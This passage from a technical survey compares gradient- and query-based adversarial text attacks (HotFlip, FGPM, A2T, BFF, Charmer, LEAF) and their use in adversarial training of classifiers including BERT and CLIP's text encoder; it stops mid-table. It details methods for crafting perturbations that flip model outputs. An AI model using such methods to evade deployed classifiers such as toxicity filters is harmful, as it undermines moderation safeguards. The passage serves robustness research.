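Exact checks save about one swap per comment but take 2.8 times as long as the ten-text beam. Most of the difference in swaps comes from the roughly 15% of comments that mainly repeat profanities. On the others, every version needed between 1.7 and 2.2 swaps. The checks don't seem worth the extra time for adversarial training, where the altered text has to be difficult but need not contain the fewest possible changes. Even the fastest search in the table, at one second per text, would take 33 hours per epoch to attack the 120,000 training items of AG's News one after another.

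### Counting the passes

A text of L characters has L(|V| − 1) possible single-character swaps, where |V| is the size of the alphabet, because each character can become any of the others. Exact scoring takes one query per swap, while HotFlip scores them all with one forward and one backward pass. AG's News items average 236 characters, according to *Evolving Character-level Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2020). *Do Convolutional Networks need to be Deep for Text Classification?* (2017) uses a typical alphabet of 69 characters. With these figures, the two passes replace 16,048 queries.

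One swap is often not enough to change the classifier's prediction. A beam search that keeps b texts for r steps needs a new gradient for each text at each step, because every swap changes the gradients at the other positions. This takes O(br) forward and backward passes. With exact scoring, the same search would query every swap for every text at every step, which takes O(brL|V|) queries.

In the *HotFlip* experiments, the beam held ten texts and the attack could change at most 10% of the characters, or 23 in an average item. The gradient search therefore needs at most 230 forward and 230 backward passes, while exact scoring needs about 3.7 million queries. If each backward pass counts as two queries, the gradient search needs at most 690, and exact scoring needs more than 5,000 times as many.

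No practical attack tests every swap, though, so this factor overstates the advantage over real alternatives. TextFooler uses 372 queries per AG's News item, fewer than the 690 for HotFlip's full beam search. The comparison is rough because TextFooler changes words and attacks a different model, and because HotFlip usually stops early. HotFlip changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, about ten per item, which corresponds to roughly 300 queries. Even so, a full beam search with gradients takes about as much computation as a good black-box attack.

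The translation experiments had similar results. In one, the attack had to remove a chosen word from the English translation of a German sentence. With gradients, it needed an average of 1.9 character changes and about 1,900 queries, compared with 6.5 changes and about 7,800 queries for an attack that made random changes. Ebrahimi and colleagues nevertheless describe the running times as comparable, because the gradient attack also runs backward passes and sorts the derivatives.

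*HotFlip*'s beam search ranks a sequence of changes by the sum of their estimated effects on the loss, each computed on the text as it stood before that change. The later version instead uses the true loss of the text so far, which the forward pass already provides, and adds an estimate only for the next change. This keeps errors in the estimates from accumulating, and it performed better.

### One backward pass per training text

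For adversarial training, Ebrahimi and colleagues dropped the beam search. They computed the gradient once for each text and applied the r highest-scoring swaps all at once. They tuned r on held-out data and set it to 20% of the characters, about 47 in an average text. The attack then takes one forward and one backward pass however many characters it changes, the same as FGSM on an image.

However, each estimate assumes the rest of the text stays the same, which is no longer true when 47 characters change together. In the example above, applying two swaps at once gives "very fine picture". "Decent" has the second-highest estimate, but it would replace the same word as "fine". The estimated change for the two swaps is 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80, although the gradient behind the 0.30 comes from a text that still contained "good". In a real news item, several of the highest-scoring swaps may fall within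 one word, where the second misspelling probably adds little to the first.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also left insertions and deletions out of training. HotFlip can estimate their effect, but only by treating each as a series of swaps. Inserting "!" into "past" to get "pas!t", for example, changes the fourth character from "t" to "!" and the empty position after it to "t". An insertion near the start of a long word shifts every later letter, and the estimate adds up a difference of derivatives for each resulting swap. HotFlip then divides the sum by the length of the combined vector, √(2N) for N swaps, so that it doesn't favor edits merely because they involve more swaps. According to Ebrahimi and colleagues, generating insertions and deletions takes n times as long as generating swaps, where n is the maximum number of characters in a word. When the attack could use swaps, insertions and deletions,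 it used swaps about 80% of the time.

The HotFlip paper compares four versions of the character-level news classifier, attacking each with a beam search limited to swaps. The first had only ordinary training. The second also trained on texts with random character changes, which is the black-box method. The third used an earlier method that adds noise to word embeddings, adapted to character embeddings. The fourth trained on HotFlip's texts. Clean error is the share of unaltered test items that a model gets wrong.

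| Training | Clean error | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise in the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip's changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

If the success rate counts only items that a model classified correctly before the attack, accuracy under attack rises from under 2% with ordinary training to 28% with HotFlip training. Training on random changes barely helps, so the benefit comes from using the gradient to choose the changes, not just from exposure to misspellings. HotFlip training also lowered the error on unaltered text by 0.62 percentage points, or about 47 of the 7,600 test items. Ebrahimi and colleagues give one figure per method, so some of this small difference may be due to chance. Training on altered texts also did better on both measures than adding noise to the embeddings.

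The attack still succeeds 69% of the time against the adversarially trained classifier, and Ebrahimi and colleagues call the remaining error unacceptable. They attribute it mainly to testing with beam search, which is strictly stronger than the one-step attack used in training. They point to the same problem with images, where the strongest attacks are too slow to train on but can break models trained on weaker ones. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model on beam-search examples. Neither training nor testing included insertions or deletions, so the results don't show how well the trained model resists them.

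### One change per word, and the threefold training time

For translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues instead use a one-shot attack that picks the change with the highest estimate in each word and applies all of these changes in parallel. A single forward and backward pass still provides all the gradients. The changes no longer cluster in a few words, and the attack doesn't have to sort the scores for the whole text. It also inserts, deletes and swaps neighbouring letters in the same proportions as a collection of natural typing errors.

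Ebrahimi and colleagues report that adversarial training with this attack is only three times slower than regular training. They give neither timings nor a breakdown, but the factor of three matches the number of times each sentence goes through the model. At every epoch, they attack each batch and train on both the original and the altered sentences, so each sentence needs three forward and backward passes: one for the attack, one to train on the original, and one to train on the altered version. If that explains the slowdown, choosing the changes takes almost no time compared with running the model.

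The table shows translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation. Each cell lists the score on unaltered sentences first and the score under the one-shot attack second.

| Translation into English from | Ordinary training | Training with random changes | Training with the one-shot attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 37.54 / 5.36 | 34.48 / 13.60 | 37.15 / 31.94 |
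| German | 31.81 / 5.50 | 28.27 / 10.79 | 31.81 / 26.51 |
| Czech | 26.44 / 5.93 | 22.31 / 8.60 | 25.53 / 19.42 |

The model trained with the one-shot attack keeps most of its quality under attack and loses at most one point on unaltered text. The middle column shows why training on random changes is a weak substitute. The German model trained this way scored 27.35 on sentences with new random changes, but only 10.79 when the gradient chose the changes. The ordinary model is so fragile that it hardly matters how the changes are chosen. In a separate comparison on German, its BLEU score was 4.74 after random swaps of neighbouring letters and 4.94 after swaps chosen by gradient.

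These gains look much larger than those on AG's News, partly because the test was easier. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained and tested the translation models with the same one-shot attack, while the news classifier was tested with a beam search that was not used in its training. The translation results are therefore little evidence of how the models would perform against a stronger attack.

Training with the one-shot attack also helped the French model handle other kinds of error, but it did not replace training on varied examples. The model scored 31.18 on sentences with keyboard typos, compared with 12.12 for the ordinary model, although it had not trained on that kind of noise. On natural misspellings, the score rose from 19.17 to 23.65. On words with their letters in random order, it rose only from 4.75 to 7.78. Another model, trained half on one-shot examples and half on random and natural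 errors, scored 34.42 on the scrambled words and 30.01 under the one-shot attack.

### Where the method stops

HotFlip works best on models that take individual characters as input, which are also unusually fragile. Such a model represents any string of letters, including misspellings, and changing one letter can change that representation a lot. In the news classifier, the words with representations closest to that of "loral", a misspelling of "local", were "moral" and "coral". The closest to "taln", from "talk", were "tall" and "tale". Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a change only if the result was not a word in the vocabulary, so that a reader would see a typo and not a different word.

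Most current classifiers take word fragments as input instead. In BERT, changing one letter can split a token into several, so the new text no longer differs from the old text by a single token swap. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that HotFlip's character gradients are valid only for character-level models. Their character attack, Charmer, queries the model instead of using gradients. It replaces each character in turn with a test character, usually a space, to find the positions that matter most, then tries the possible changes there. Against BERT on AG's News, Charmer succeeded 98.5% of the time and took 8.7 seconds per item, compared with 79.0% and 3.8 seconds for TextFooler.

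The gradient can still score swaps of whole tokens in BERT, but preserving the text's meaning is difficult. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried HotFlip on a word-level classifier of film reviews. They allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and did not replace common function words. In one odd result, the classifier changed its answer on a scathing review when "good" became "terrific". With one or two swaps, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly.

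## How were synonym attacks made fast enough to train on?

Two attacks from 2021 made it practical to train on synonym substitutions. The Fast Gradient Projection Method (FGPM) applies HotFlip's estimate to the words in a synonym set, using the gradient to choose both the word to change and its replacement. Attacking to Training (A2T) uses the gradient only to decide which words to try changing first, then tests possible replacements by querying the model.

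*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) reports that earlier adversarial training with slower synonym attacks did not protect classifiers effectively, especially on IMDB and on Yahoo! Answers, which has 1.4 million training texts. It suggests this may be because adversarial training needs far more adversarial examples than there are original texts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, add that slow attacks cannot generate enough fresh adversarial examples during training.

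### How FGPM chooses a replacement

FGPM gives each word $w_i$ in the text a synonym set, which contains every word within a distance δ of it among the counter-fitted embeddings:

$$S(w_i,\delta)=\{\hat{w} : \|\hat{w}-w_i\|_2\le\delta\}$$

Wang and colleagues set δ to 0.5. The attack then scores each synonym with the first-order estimate:

$$(\hat{w}-w_i)\cdot\nabla_{w_i}J(\theta,x,y)$$

This is the same product of embedding change and gradient that HotFlip uses for words. It equals the length of the gradient multiplied by how far the synonym lies in the gradient's direction. That second quantity is a projection, hence the method's name. The attack works as follows:

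1. Look up the synonym set of every word in the original text.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the gradient at every word.
3. Find the best-scoring synonym for each word, and make the one replacement with the highest score in the whole text.
4. Run the classifier on the new text. If the label is wrong and fewer than 25% of the words have changed, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2, up to a maximum number of rounds.

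In a 44-word news item, the limit allows ten changed words. The attack may change the same word again in a later round, but only to a synonym of the original word. Without this rule, "good" could become "decent", then "respectable", then "respectful".

In the earlier example of "very good film", FGPM would first choose "fine", which has the highest estimate but does not change the label. It would then compute a new gradient for "very fine film". "Decent" is still available as a synonym of the original word "good", so the attack can replace "fine" with "decent" in the second round.

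One of Wang and colleagues' examples from Yahoo! Answers is about a mother and daughter who want to move to Manhattan. FGPM replaced "jobs" with "work" and "apparel" with "clothe", which changed the classifier's answer from Business & Finance (68.2% confidence) to Education & Reference (44.3%).

"Clothe" is a verb, and the sentence needs a noun. FGPM has no part-of-speech filter or sentence encoder to prevent such errors. Some of its examples are plainly ungrammatical, although Wang and colleagues consider their examples basically consistent with the originals in syntax and meaning. A "high school student" becomes a "high school schoolchildren", and "doing another course" becomes "fact another course". The changes are easy to notice, but a person could probably still tell what each question is about, so the correct label stays the same.

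### What one round costs

If each word in the 44-word news item had five synonyms, testing them all would take 220 queries per round. FGPM runs one forward and one backward pass per round, which together take about as long as three queries. It can also use the forward pass to check whether the previous replacement changed the label. Ten rounds of FGPM would then take about as long as 30 queries, while the exhaustive attack would need 2,200.

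The measured speedup is smaller than this factor of 73. Wang and colleagues timed FGPM and three query-based attacks, each on 200 texts. GSA, the greedy search attack, picks the synonym that lowers the classifier's confidence most. PWWS is the attack described earlier that ranks words more thoroughly, and IGA is an improved genetic attack. The classifiers included a convolutional network (CNN), which processes short runs of words in parallel, and an LSTM, which reads a text word by word. DBPedia is a set of encyclopaedia entries in 14 classes.

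| Dataset and model | FGPM (seconds) | GSA (seconds) | PWWS (seconds) | IGA (seconds) | GSA time ÷ FGPM time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, CNN | 8 | 276 | 122 | 965 | 35 |
| AG's News, LSTM | 29 | 643 | 28,203 | 47,142 | 22 |
| DBPedia, CNN | 8 | 616 | 204 | 1,369 | 77 |
| DBPedia, LSTM | 34 | 1,006 | 34,753 | 69,770 | 30 |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 26 | 1,257 | 643 | 893 | 48 |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 193 | 2,234 | 98,141 | 132,044 | 12 |

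Wang and colleagues describe FGPM as "about 20 times faster" than existing methods. This matches the total times over all their experiments, which also included a bidirectional LSTM. GSA took 10,358 seconds and FGPM took 559, a factor of 18.5. Yahoo! Answers accounts for three quarters of FGPM's total, and FGPM's advantage on the two LSTMs was smallest on that dataset. FGPM was more than 20 times faster than GSA in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and model.

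On the CNNs, though, PWWS was faster than GSA, and so was an older gradient attack that Wang and colleagues restricted to synonyms. The older attack took 120 seconds on Yahoo! Answers, less than five times as long as FGPM. It picks the word whose difference from the original best matches the gradient in sign, ignoring the size of each derivative. It was much weaker, leaving the CNN with 38% accuracy, compared with 6% under FGPM.

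PWWS took 231 times as long on the AG's News LSTM as on the CNN, while GSA took only 2.3 times as long. Both attacks rely on queries, so the LSTM's slower processing can't explain the difference. The way the code ran the queries probably explains at least part of it. Because run times depend on the code as well as the search method, the claim that FGPM is 970 times faster than IGA is weak evidence of how the two methods compare.

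Despite its speed, FGPM lowered accuracy more than GSA did in all nine combinations and was usually close to PWWS. On the AG's News LSTM, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 31% under FGPM, 30% under PWWS and 26.5% under IGA. FGPM's advantage over GSA is surprising, because GSA measures the effect of each synonym and FGPM only estimates it. The advantage must come from something other than more accurate scores, perhaps the order of replacements or the option of changing a word again.

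The times for 200 texts also give a rough idea of how long the attacks would take during training. AG's News has 120,000 training items, 600 times as many. At the same speed, attacking each item once on the LSTM would take 4.8 hours with FGPM and 4.5 days with GSA.

### ATFL, the training method built on FGPM

Wang and colleagues call their training method ATFL, for adversarial training with FGPM enhanced by logit pairing. During training, it runs FGPM on each text against the current model and minimises

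$$\alpha L(\theta,x,y)+(1-\alpha)L(\theta,x_{\text{adv}},y)+\lambda\,\|F(x)-F(x_{\text{adv}})\|$$

The first two terms are the usual mixture of loss on the original and the altered text. F(x) is the list of logits, the raw scores for all classes before the model converts them to probabilities. The third term, which comes from *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, penalises the model for giving the two texts different scores. If the logits are (4, 1) for the original and (2, 2.5) for the altered text, the straight-line distance between them is 2.5, so with λ = 0.5 the penalty is 1.25. Wang and colleagues set both α and λ to 0.5 without tuning them.

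The next table shows accuracy on the same 200 test texts without an attack, under FGPM and under IGA.

| Dataset and model | Ordinary training: no attack / FGPM / IGA | ATFL: no attack / FGPM / IGA |
|---|---|---|
| AG's News, CNN | 87.5% / 37.5% / 30.0% | 89.0% / 88.0% / 88.0% |
| AG's News, LSTM | 90.5% / 31.0% / 26.5% | 91.5% / 88.0% / 88.0% |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 71.5% / 6.0% / 3.5% | 72.0% / 64.0% / 62.5% |
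| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 72.5% / 17.0% / 5.5% | 74.0% / 68.5% / 67.5% |

On the AG's News CNN, accuracy fell by one percentage point, or two texts out of 200. GSA, PWWS and IGA, which use no gradients, also left accuracy at 88%. This suggests that FGPM didn't fail merely because training had made the model's gradients useless to an attacker, which can happen without making the model robust. On the full test sets, ATFL lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 to 1.3 points.

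Part of this robustness comes from the logit-pairing term rather than the fast attack. The AG's News CNN reached 88% under both FGPM and IGA with the term, but 78% and 75% without it. The gain was smaller for the LSTM (from 83% to 88% under FGPM) and one point for the bidirectional LSTM. Even a small weight seems to be enough, since the CNN reached 86% under FGPM with λ = 0.1.

The pairing term alone barely improved robustness. Wang and colleagues also tried an adaptation of TRADES, a training method for images, that kept the pairing term but left out the loss on the altered text. The CNN's accuracy under FGPM was 40%, compared with 37.5% after ordinary training. They conclude that text needs its own training methods. But a different weight on the pairing term might have changed the result, so the experiment is weak evidence against image methods in general.

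### How far the ATFL results reach

With only 200 test texts, an accuracy of 88% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. ATFL clearly helped even so, but differences of two or three points between settings could be due to chance.

*Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022), a later paper by three of the same researchers, used 1,000 test texts. The Yahoo! Answers CNN trained with ATFL had 62.5% accuracy under PWWS, the same as in the first paper. The IMDB CNN reached 63.6%, compared with 0.6% after ordinary training, but its clean accuracy fell from 89.7% to 85%, a much larger loss than on the topic datasets. One word can decide whether a review is positive but rarely decides a text's topic, so loosely filtered synonyms may give more reviews a wrong label.

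Both papers tested ATFL on the kind of substitution it had trained on. In all their experiments, Yang, Wang and He allowed each word at most eight synonyms, all within a distance of 0.5 in the counter-fitted embeddings. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) criticizes ATFL and similar methods for needing this synonym information in advance. Someone who trains a classifier may not know which synonym list an attacker will use.

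Wang and colleagues give no training times for ATFL in the main paper or appendix, but Yang, Wang and He do. A CNN training epoch on IMDB took 15 minutes with ATFL and about one minute with ordinary training. For the bidirectional LSTM on Yahoo! Answers, an epoch took 573 minutes with ATFL, 44 times as long as the 13 minutes with ordinary training. Yang, Wang and He describe training with such fast white-box attacks as still dozens of times slower than ordinary training.

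These times also show that scaling up the attack time for 200 test texts overestimates training time. FGPM took 199 seconds to attack 200 Yahoo! Answers texts on the bidirectional LSTM. At that speed, the full training set would take 16 days, not 573 minutes. Training probably ran the attack on many texts in parallel, and it may also have allowed fewer replacements or used faster hardware. The 4.8 hours calculated for AG's News is therefore probably too high as well.

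### A2T uses the gradient only to rank words

Yoo and Qi wanted to train BERT and RoBERTa, which are much larger than the networks in the ATFL experiments. They kept TextFooler's overall procedure and replaced its two most expensive parts. The first was the ranking by deletion. A2T instead computes the importance of each word from the gradient at its embedding $e_i$:

$$I(x_i)=\|\nabla_{e_i}L(\theta,x,y)\|_1$$

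The subscript 1 means that the attack sums the absolute values of each word's derivatives. For "very good film", with gradients of (0.2, −0.1), (−0.4, 0.6) and (−0.2, 0.2), the importances are 0.3, 1.0 and 0.4. A2T would therefore start with "good". It would query the classifier with "decent", "fine" and "great" in its place and find that "decent" changes the label, whereas FGPM's estimate had ranked "fine" first.

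A2T can still rank a word highly when none of its synonyms would raise the loss much. A large gradient shows that the loss is sensitive to the word's embedding, but the synonyms may all lie in directions where the loss hardly rises. A2T then wastes queries trying them.

The Universal Sentence Encoder also took a lot of computation, so A2T replaces it with a model based on DistilBERT. A2T takes the 20 nearest neighbours of a word in the counter-fitted embedding and keeps those with the same part of speech and a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original word. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, up to a maximum of 1.) The whole text must also have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original, and at most 10% of its words may change. In the TextAttack library's implementation, *A2T*, the attack also skips common function words and never changes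 a word twice. Yoo and Qi allow 200 queries per text during training and 2,000 when testing a model.

They timed the changes on 1,000 IMDB reviews with a BERT classifier:

| Attack | Seconds for 1,000 reviews | Time saved compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17,268 | – |
| TextFooler with gradient ranking | 8,760 | 49% |
| A2T | 5,988 | 32% |

The new ranking accounts for three quarters of the total saving. The smaller encoder probably accounts for much of the rest, but A2T also tries 20 neighbours per word where TextFooler usually tries 50, and it applies stricter limits. The table doesn't separate these effects. At six seconds per review, attacking all 20,000 training reviews one after another would still take 33 hours, though Yoo and Qi attack only a fifth of them in each epoch.

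### Fast per text or fast per adversarial example

A2T's strict limits make it fail more often than TextFooler. Yoo and Qi skip texts on which the attack fails and sample others instead, so failures add to the time needed for each adversarial example. On IMDB, A2T succeeded against 42.9% of the reviews and TextFooler against 85%. Dividing the times above by these rates gives about 14 seconds per adversarial example for A2T and 20 for TextFooler. By this rough measure, A2T is about 1.5 times as fast per adversarial example, although it is about three times as fast per attempt.

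On shorter texts, A2T can be slower than TextFooler. In *SemRoDe*, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) measured how long each attack took to generate adversarial examples for 10% of MR, a dataset of single-sentence film reviews. A2T took 2,655 units of GPU time (they do not state the unit), and TextFooler took between 473 and 537.

One likely reason is that A2T succeeds less often on this dataset. Yoo and Qi report that TextFooler succeeded against 91.6% of the sentences and A2T against 20.9%, so to collect 100 adversarial examples, TextFooler would have to attack about 109 sentences and A2T about 478. Gradient ranking also saves little on a 20-word sentence, because ranking by deletion takes only about 20 queries. The A2T figure may also include fresh examples for later epochs, since the method normally runs its attack before each epoch.

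However, a more permissive attack is not necessarily better for training. TextFooler finds more examples partly because its filters allow more replacements that change the meaning. Yoo and Qi saw the effect of such replacements when they trained with A2T-MLM, a variant that takes its replacements from BERT's language model, as BAE does. Clean accuracy fell on all four of their datasets, for both BERT and RoBERTa.

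### What A2T training achieved

The original version of A2T did not have this drawback. The next table shows BERT's results before and after training with that version. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Dataset | Success rate of A2T: ordinary / trained | Clean accuracy: ordinary / trained |
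|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 42.9% / 12.7% | 93.97% / 94.49% |
| MR | 20.9% / 13.2% | 85.40% / 85.61% |
| Yelp | 25.4% / 11.5% | 96.34% / 96.68% |
| SNLI | 53.3% / 15.6% | 90.29% / 90.16% |

Accuracy under attack on IMDB rose from 54% to 82%, if the success rate counts only reviews that the model classified correctly before the attack. The improvement was smaller against attacks not used in training. RoBERTa's results followed the same pattern. A2T's success rate on IMDB fell from 34.3% to 12.4%, and clean accuracy rose slightly on every dataset except SNLI.

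Some of the gain would have come from any additional training text. Yoo and Qi also trained BERT on reviews machine-translated into German and back into English, regardless of the classifier's mistakes. A2T's success rate on IMDB then fell from 42.9% to 33.1%. Adversarial training lowered it much further, so it clearly helped on that dataset. On MR, back-translation had almost no effect.

An independent test found much less improvement. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) trained BERT with A2T and also measured about six seconds per adversarial example. But the attack's success rate fell only from 59.5% to 51.1% on IMDB and from 33.8% to 27.6% on MR. Clean accuracy also fell, from 93.49% to 92.59% on IMDB and from 85.27% to 83.58% on MR.

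A2T fooled one team's ordinary model on 42.9% of reviews and the other's on 59.5%, so the models or the attack settings must have differed. Altinisik and colleagues describe their model as BERT-small, which may be one difference. They suggest that clean accuracy fell because some substitutions changed a text's meaning and made its label wrong. The two experiments show that A2T training makes the A2T attack less successful, but the large reduction on IMDB and the higher clean accuracy are uncertain.

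### Choosing the word, or the replacement as well

The two attacks differ in more than their use of the gradient:

| | FGPM | A2T |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the word to change | First-order estimate for its best synonym | Size of the gradient |
| Choice of the replacement | First-order estimate | Queries, for up to 20 candidates |
| Gradient computations | One per replacement | One per text |
| Checks on meaning | Distance between word embeddings | Word similarity, part of speech and sentence similarity |
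| Limit on changed words | Under 25% | 10% |
| Classifiers tested | CNN, LSTM, bidirectional LSTM | BERT, RoBERTa |

FGPM needs no queries to choose among synonyms but, judging by pass counts, it is not much faster than A2T. Ten replacements in a news item take FGPM about as long as 30 queries. In the tests described earlier, A2T averaged 27 queries per AG's News item, plus one forward and one backward pass, because it changes few words and stops when it succeeds.

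Much of FGPM's speed probably comes from not running a part-of-speech tagger or a sentence encoder, while A2T has to encode every candidate text that passes its other filters. FGPM took 0.15 seconds per news item with an LSTM, and A2T took six seconds per film review with BERT, but these times don't show how much the extra checks matter because the texts, the classifiers and probably the hardware were all different. A direct comparison would require running both attacks on the same model with the same filters.

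Using the gradient to choose the replacement also causes a problem with BERT. FGPM has to subtract one word's embedding from another's, but BERT splits many words into several fragments, each with its own embedding. This may be why Wang and colleagues did not extend ATFL to BERT. A2T avoids the problem by ranking each word by the average importance of its fragments and testing replacements with queries that work however BERT splits the words.

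Adding common words to BERT's vocabulary, so that each has a single embedding, should allow FGPM to score synonyms in BERT. Yang, Wang and He did this for a different defence that also compares whole words. They set each new embedding to the average of the embeddings of the word's fragments, then trained the model as usual. The vocabulary, and with it the embedding table, grew from 30,522 to 59,734 entries, while clean accuracy on IMDB fell only from 92.4% to 92.2%.

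Other current work swaps tokens instead of whole words. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combines HotFlip's gradient-guided swaps with PGD and two other methods to train models that score texts. The combined training took about 20 hours on one H100 GPU for a retrieval model built on BERT, and about nine hours on four H100s for a reward model with three billion parameters.

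## Can adversarial texts be sampled, generated by a trained model, or made less often?

A program can alter a text without an attack by replacing words with permitted synonyms chosen at random. This requires no gradients or queries to the classifier, but the new text may not be harder to classify than the original. When Ivgi and Berant compared attacking each text once with attacking at every training step, they also measured how much these randomly altered texts help.

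### Random variants instead of a search

For each training text, they drew between 1 and 12 random variants, added them to the originals and trained a model on the enlarged set. To reduce the computation needed for sampling, they ran all the filters beforehand on every possible single-word substitution and stored those that passed. They could do this because the filters evaluate each substitution using the words around it in the original text.

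The two searches in the experiment, TextFooler and BFF, used the same stored lists. BFF is Ivgi and Berant's own attack, described in the next part. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and its classifier is a large version of RoBERTa. A text counts as correctly classified under attack only if neither search can change the answer with 2,000 queries each.

| Altered texts used in training | IMDB: accuracy under attack | IMDB: overhead ratio | BoolQ: accuracy under attack | BoolQ: overhead ratio |
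|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 1 | 50.0% | 1 |
| 4 random variants, made once | 57.0% | 4.5 | 58.4% | 5.1 |
| 8 random variants, made once | 60.9% | 8.0 | 61.3% | 9.3 |
| 12 random variants, made once | 60.1% | 11.5 | 63.0% | 13.2 |
| TextFooler, once | 49.0% | 56.1 | 61.5% | 8.6 |
| BFF, once | 54.3% | 60.0 | 62.3% | 63.2 |
| Worst of 1,000 random variants, at every step | 68.5% | 249.3 | 66.0% | 280.4 |
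| TextFooler, at every step | 67.4% | 58.0 | 65.3% | 28.1 |
| BFF, at every step | 78.9% | 270.7 | 68.7% | 215.9 |

Adding four random variants makes the training set five times as large, and training took about five times as long. With 12 variants, the set is 13 times as large, and training took 11.5 and 13.2 times as long. Nearly all the extra time therefore comes from training on more text rather than from sampling the variants.

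Ivgi and Berant report that random variants give about the same robustness as a one-time attack, for roughly a tenth of the training time. They call the common practice of attacking once "misguided". The evidence is strong on IMDB, where eight random variants beat both one-time attacks by more than six points in about a seventh of the time. It is weaker on BoolQ, where one-time TextFooler matched the accuracy of eight random variants in slightly less time. Results were also close on SST-2, a set of single-sentence reviews, where 12 random variants reached 84.2% with an overhead ratio of 6.3 and one-time BFF reached 84.6% with a ratio of 5.4. Random variants save less time when the search they replace is already quick, as it is on short sentences.

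Random variants also keep the correct label more reliably than BFF texts do. The graduate students who checked the texts were right on 98% of the random variants on IMDB and 91.5% on BoolQ, compared with 96% and 83.5% for the BFF texts. An attack searches for texts that change the classifier's answer, so if the filters let through a substitution that changes the correct answer, the attack is likely to find it, while a random draw seldom will.

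### What a search at every step adds

BFF stands for best-first search over a factorized graph. The factorization splits each substitution into two decisions, first the position and then the word. An average IMDB review has 97 words that an attack may replace, with 3.6 permitted synonyms each, so a full greedy search, which tests every possible substitution, takes about 350 queries to choose one. BFF tests each position with one random synonym, then tries all the synonyms only at the position it selects, which takes about 101 queries. Within the training limit of 1,000 queries per text, BFF can make about ten substitutions, while the full greedy search can make only two.

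Best-first search also lets the attack return to earlier texts. Suppose one substitution lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.60 and another lowers it to 0.65. A greedy search continues from the first text and discards the second, but the only texts with a probability below 0.5 may be those that build on the second. BFF keeps every text it has scored in a list and continues from the one with the lowest probability that it has not yet extended. It therefore returns to the second text when the remaining texts built on the first all have probabilities above 0.65. Keeping the list adds almost no computation, because the attack has already made the queries.

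Running this search at every training step gave by far the best result on IMDB. Sampling took a similar amount of time and did much worse. In the sampling version, the program draws 1,000 random variants of a text, runs the classifier on all of them and trains on the one with the lowest probability for the correct label. If a backward pass takes as long as two queries, 1,000 queries and two training updates take as long as 335 ordinary updates. The measured ratio was 249, not far below that. TextFooler came within about a point of sampling's result in a quarter of the time on IMDB and a tenth on BoolQ. A search can stop as soon as the label changes, while this kind of sampling always uses its full allowance of queries. Sampling is therefore a slow way to carry out an attack, though it saves time when it replaces the attack altogether.

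It also leaves weaknesses that a search can find. On IMDB, models trained on the worst of 1,000 random variants and models trained with BFF both reached 87.0% accuracy under a random attack. Under BFF itself, the first fell to 68.5% and the second to 79.0%. (Because of the long training times, the IMDB figures for attacks at every step come from single runs.)

Ivgi and Berant did not test the fastest way of sampling during training, which is to draw one new variant of each text per epoch and train on it without checking whether it is difficult. Judging by the number of passes through the model, this would only double the training time. A later experiment with single characters includes this method.

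### Sampling positions and characters

That experiment starts from Charmer, the character attack described earlier, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues built for testing finished models. To cover insertions as well as replacements, Charmer places an empty slot before, between and after the letters. "Hello" then has 11 positions, and a text of L characters has 2L + 1. Writing a letter into an empty slot inserts it, and emptying an occupied slot deletes one. Charmer tests each position once, then tries every character of the alphabet at the n positions where the loss was highest. One change therefore takes about

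$$(2L+1) + n\,|V|$$

queries, where |V| is the size of the alphabet. After each change, Charmer scores all the positions again. The longest items in AG's News have 844 characters, so ranking the positions takes 1,689 queries before the attack has tried a single letter.

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, remove the dependence on length. Their method, LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), changes one character as follows:

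1. Pick ρ positions at random in each text of the batch and put a space in each.
2. Run the model on all these versions together, and keep the position with the highest loss in each text.
3. Pick ρ random characters for that position.
4. Run the model on all the new versions together, and keep the one with the highest loss.

Every text needs 2ρ evaluations, whatever its length. With ρ = 50 and 128 texts per batch, the model processes 6,400 texts in each of two rounds.

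The sample only has to include a bad position, though it will usually miss the single worst one. The chance that at least one randomly chosen position is among the worst 5% is 92% with 50 positions and 64% with 20, whether the text is a short caption or a long article.

The model in these experiments is the text encoder of CLIP, a system that turns images and captions into vectors in a shared space, so that a picture and its description lie close together. Other systems use the encoder as a component, for example to generate images from text. LEAF therefore doesn't train it on class labels, but to keep its vectors in place:

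$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{S_i'} \left\| f_{\theta_0}(S_i)-f_{\theta}(S_i')\right\|_2^2$$

Here f_θ₀ is the original encoder, f_θ is the one being trained, and S′ᵢ is a version of caption Sᵢ within a fixed Levenshtein distance, usually one character. The loss is high when the vector f_θ produces for the altered caption is far from the vector f_θ₀ produces for the unaltered one. To classify news with CLIP, one represents each class with a picture and chooses the class whose picture vector is nearest to the news item's vector.

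In the LEAF paper, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a small CLIP encoder for one epoch with each attack. They then tested each encoder on AG's News against Charmer with n = 20, limited to one changed character.

| Attack used in training | Evaluations per text | Seconds per batch of 128 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
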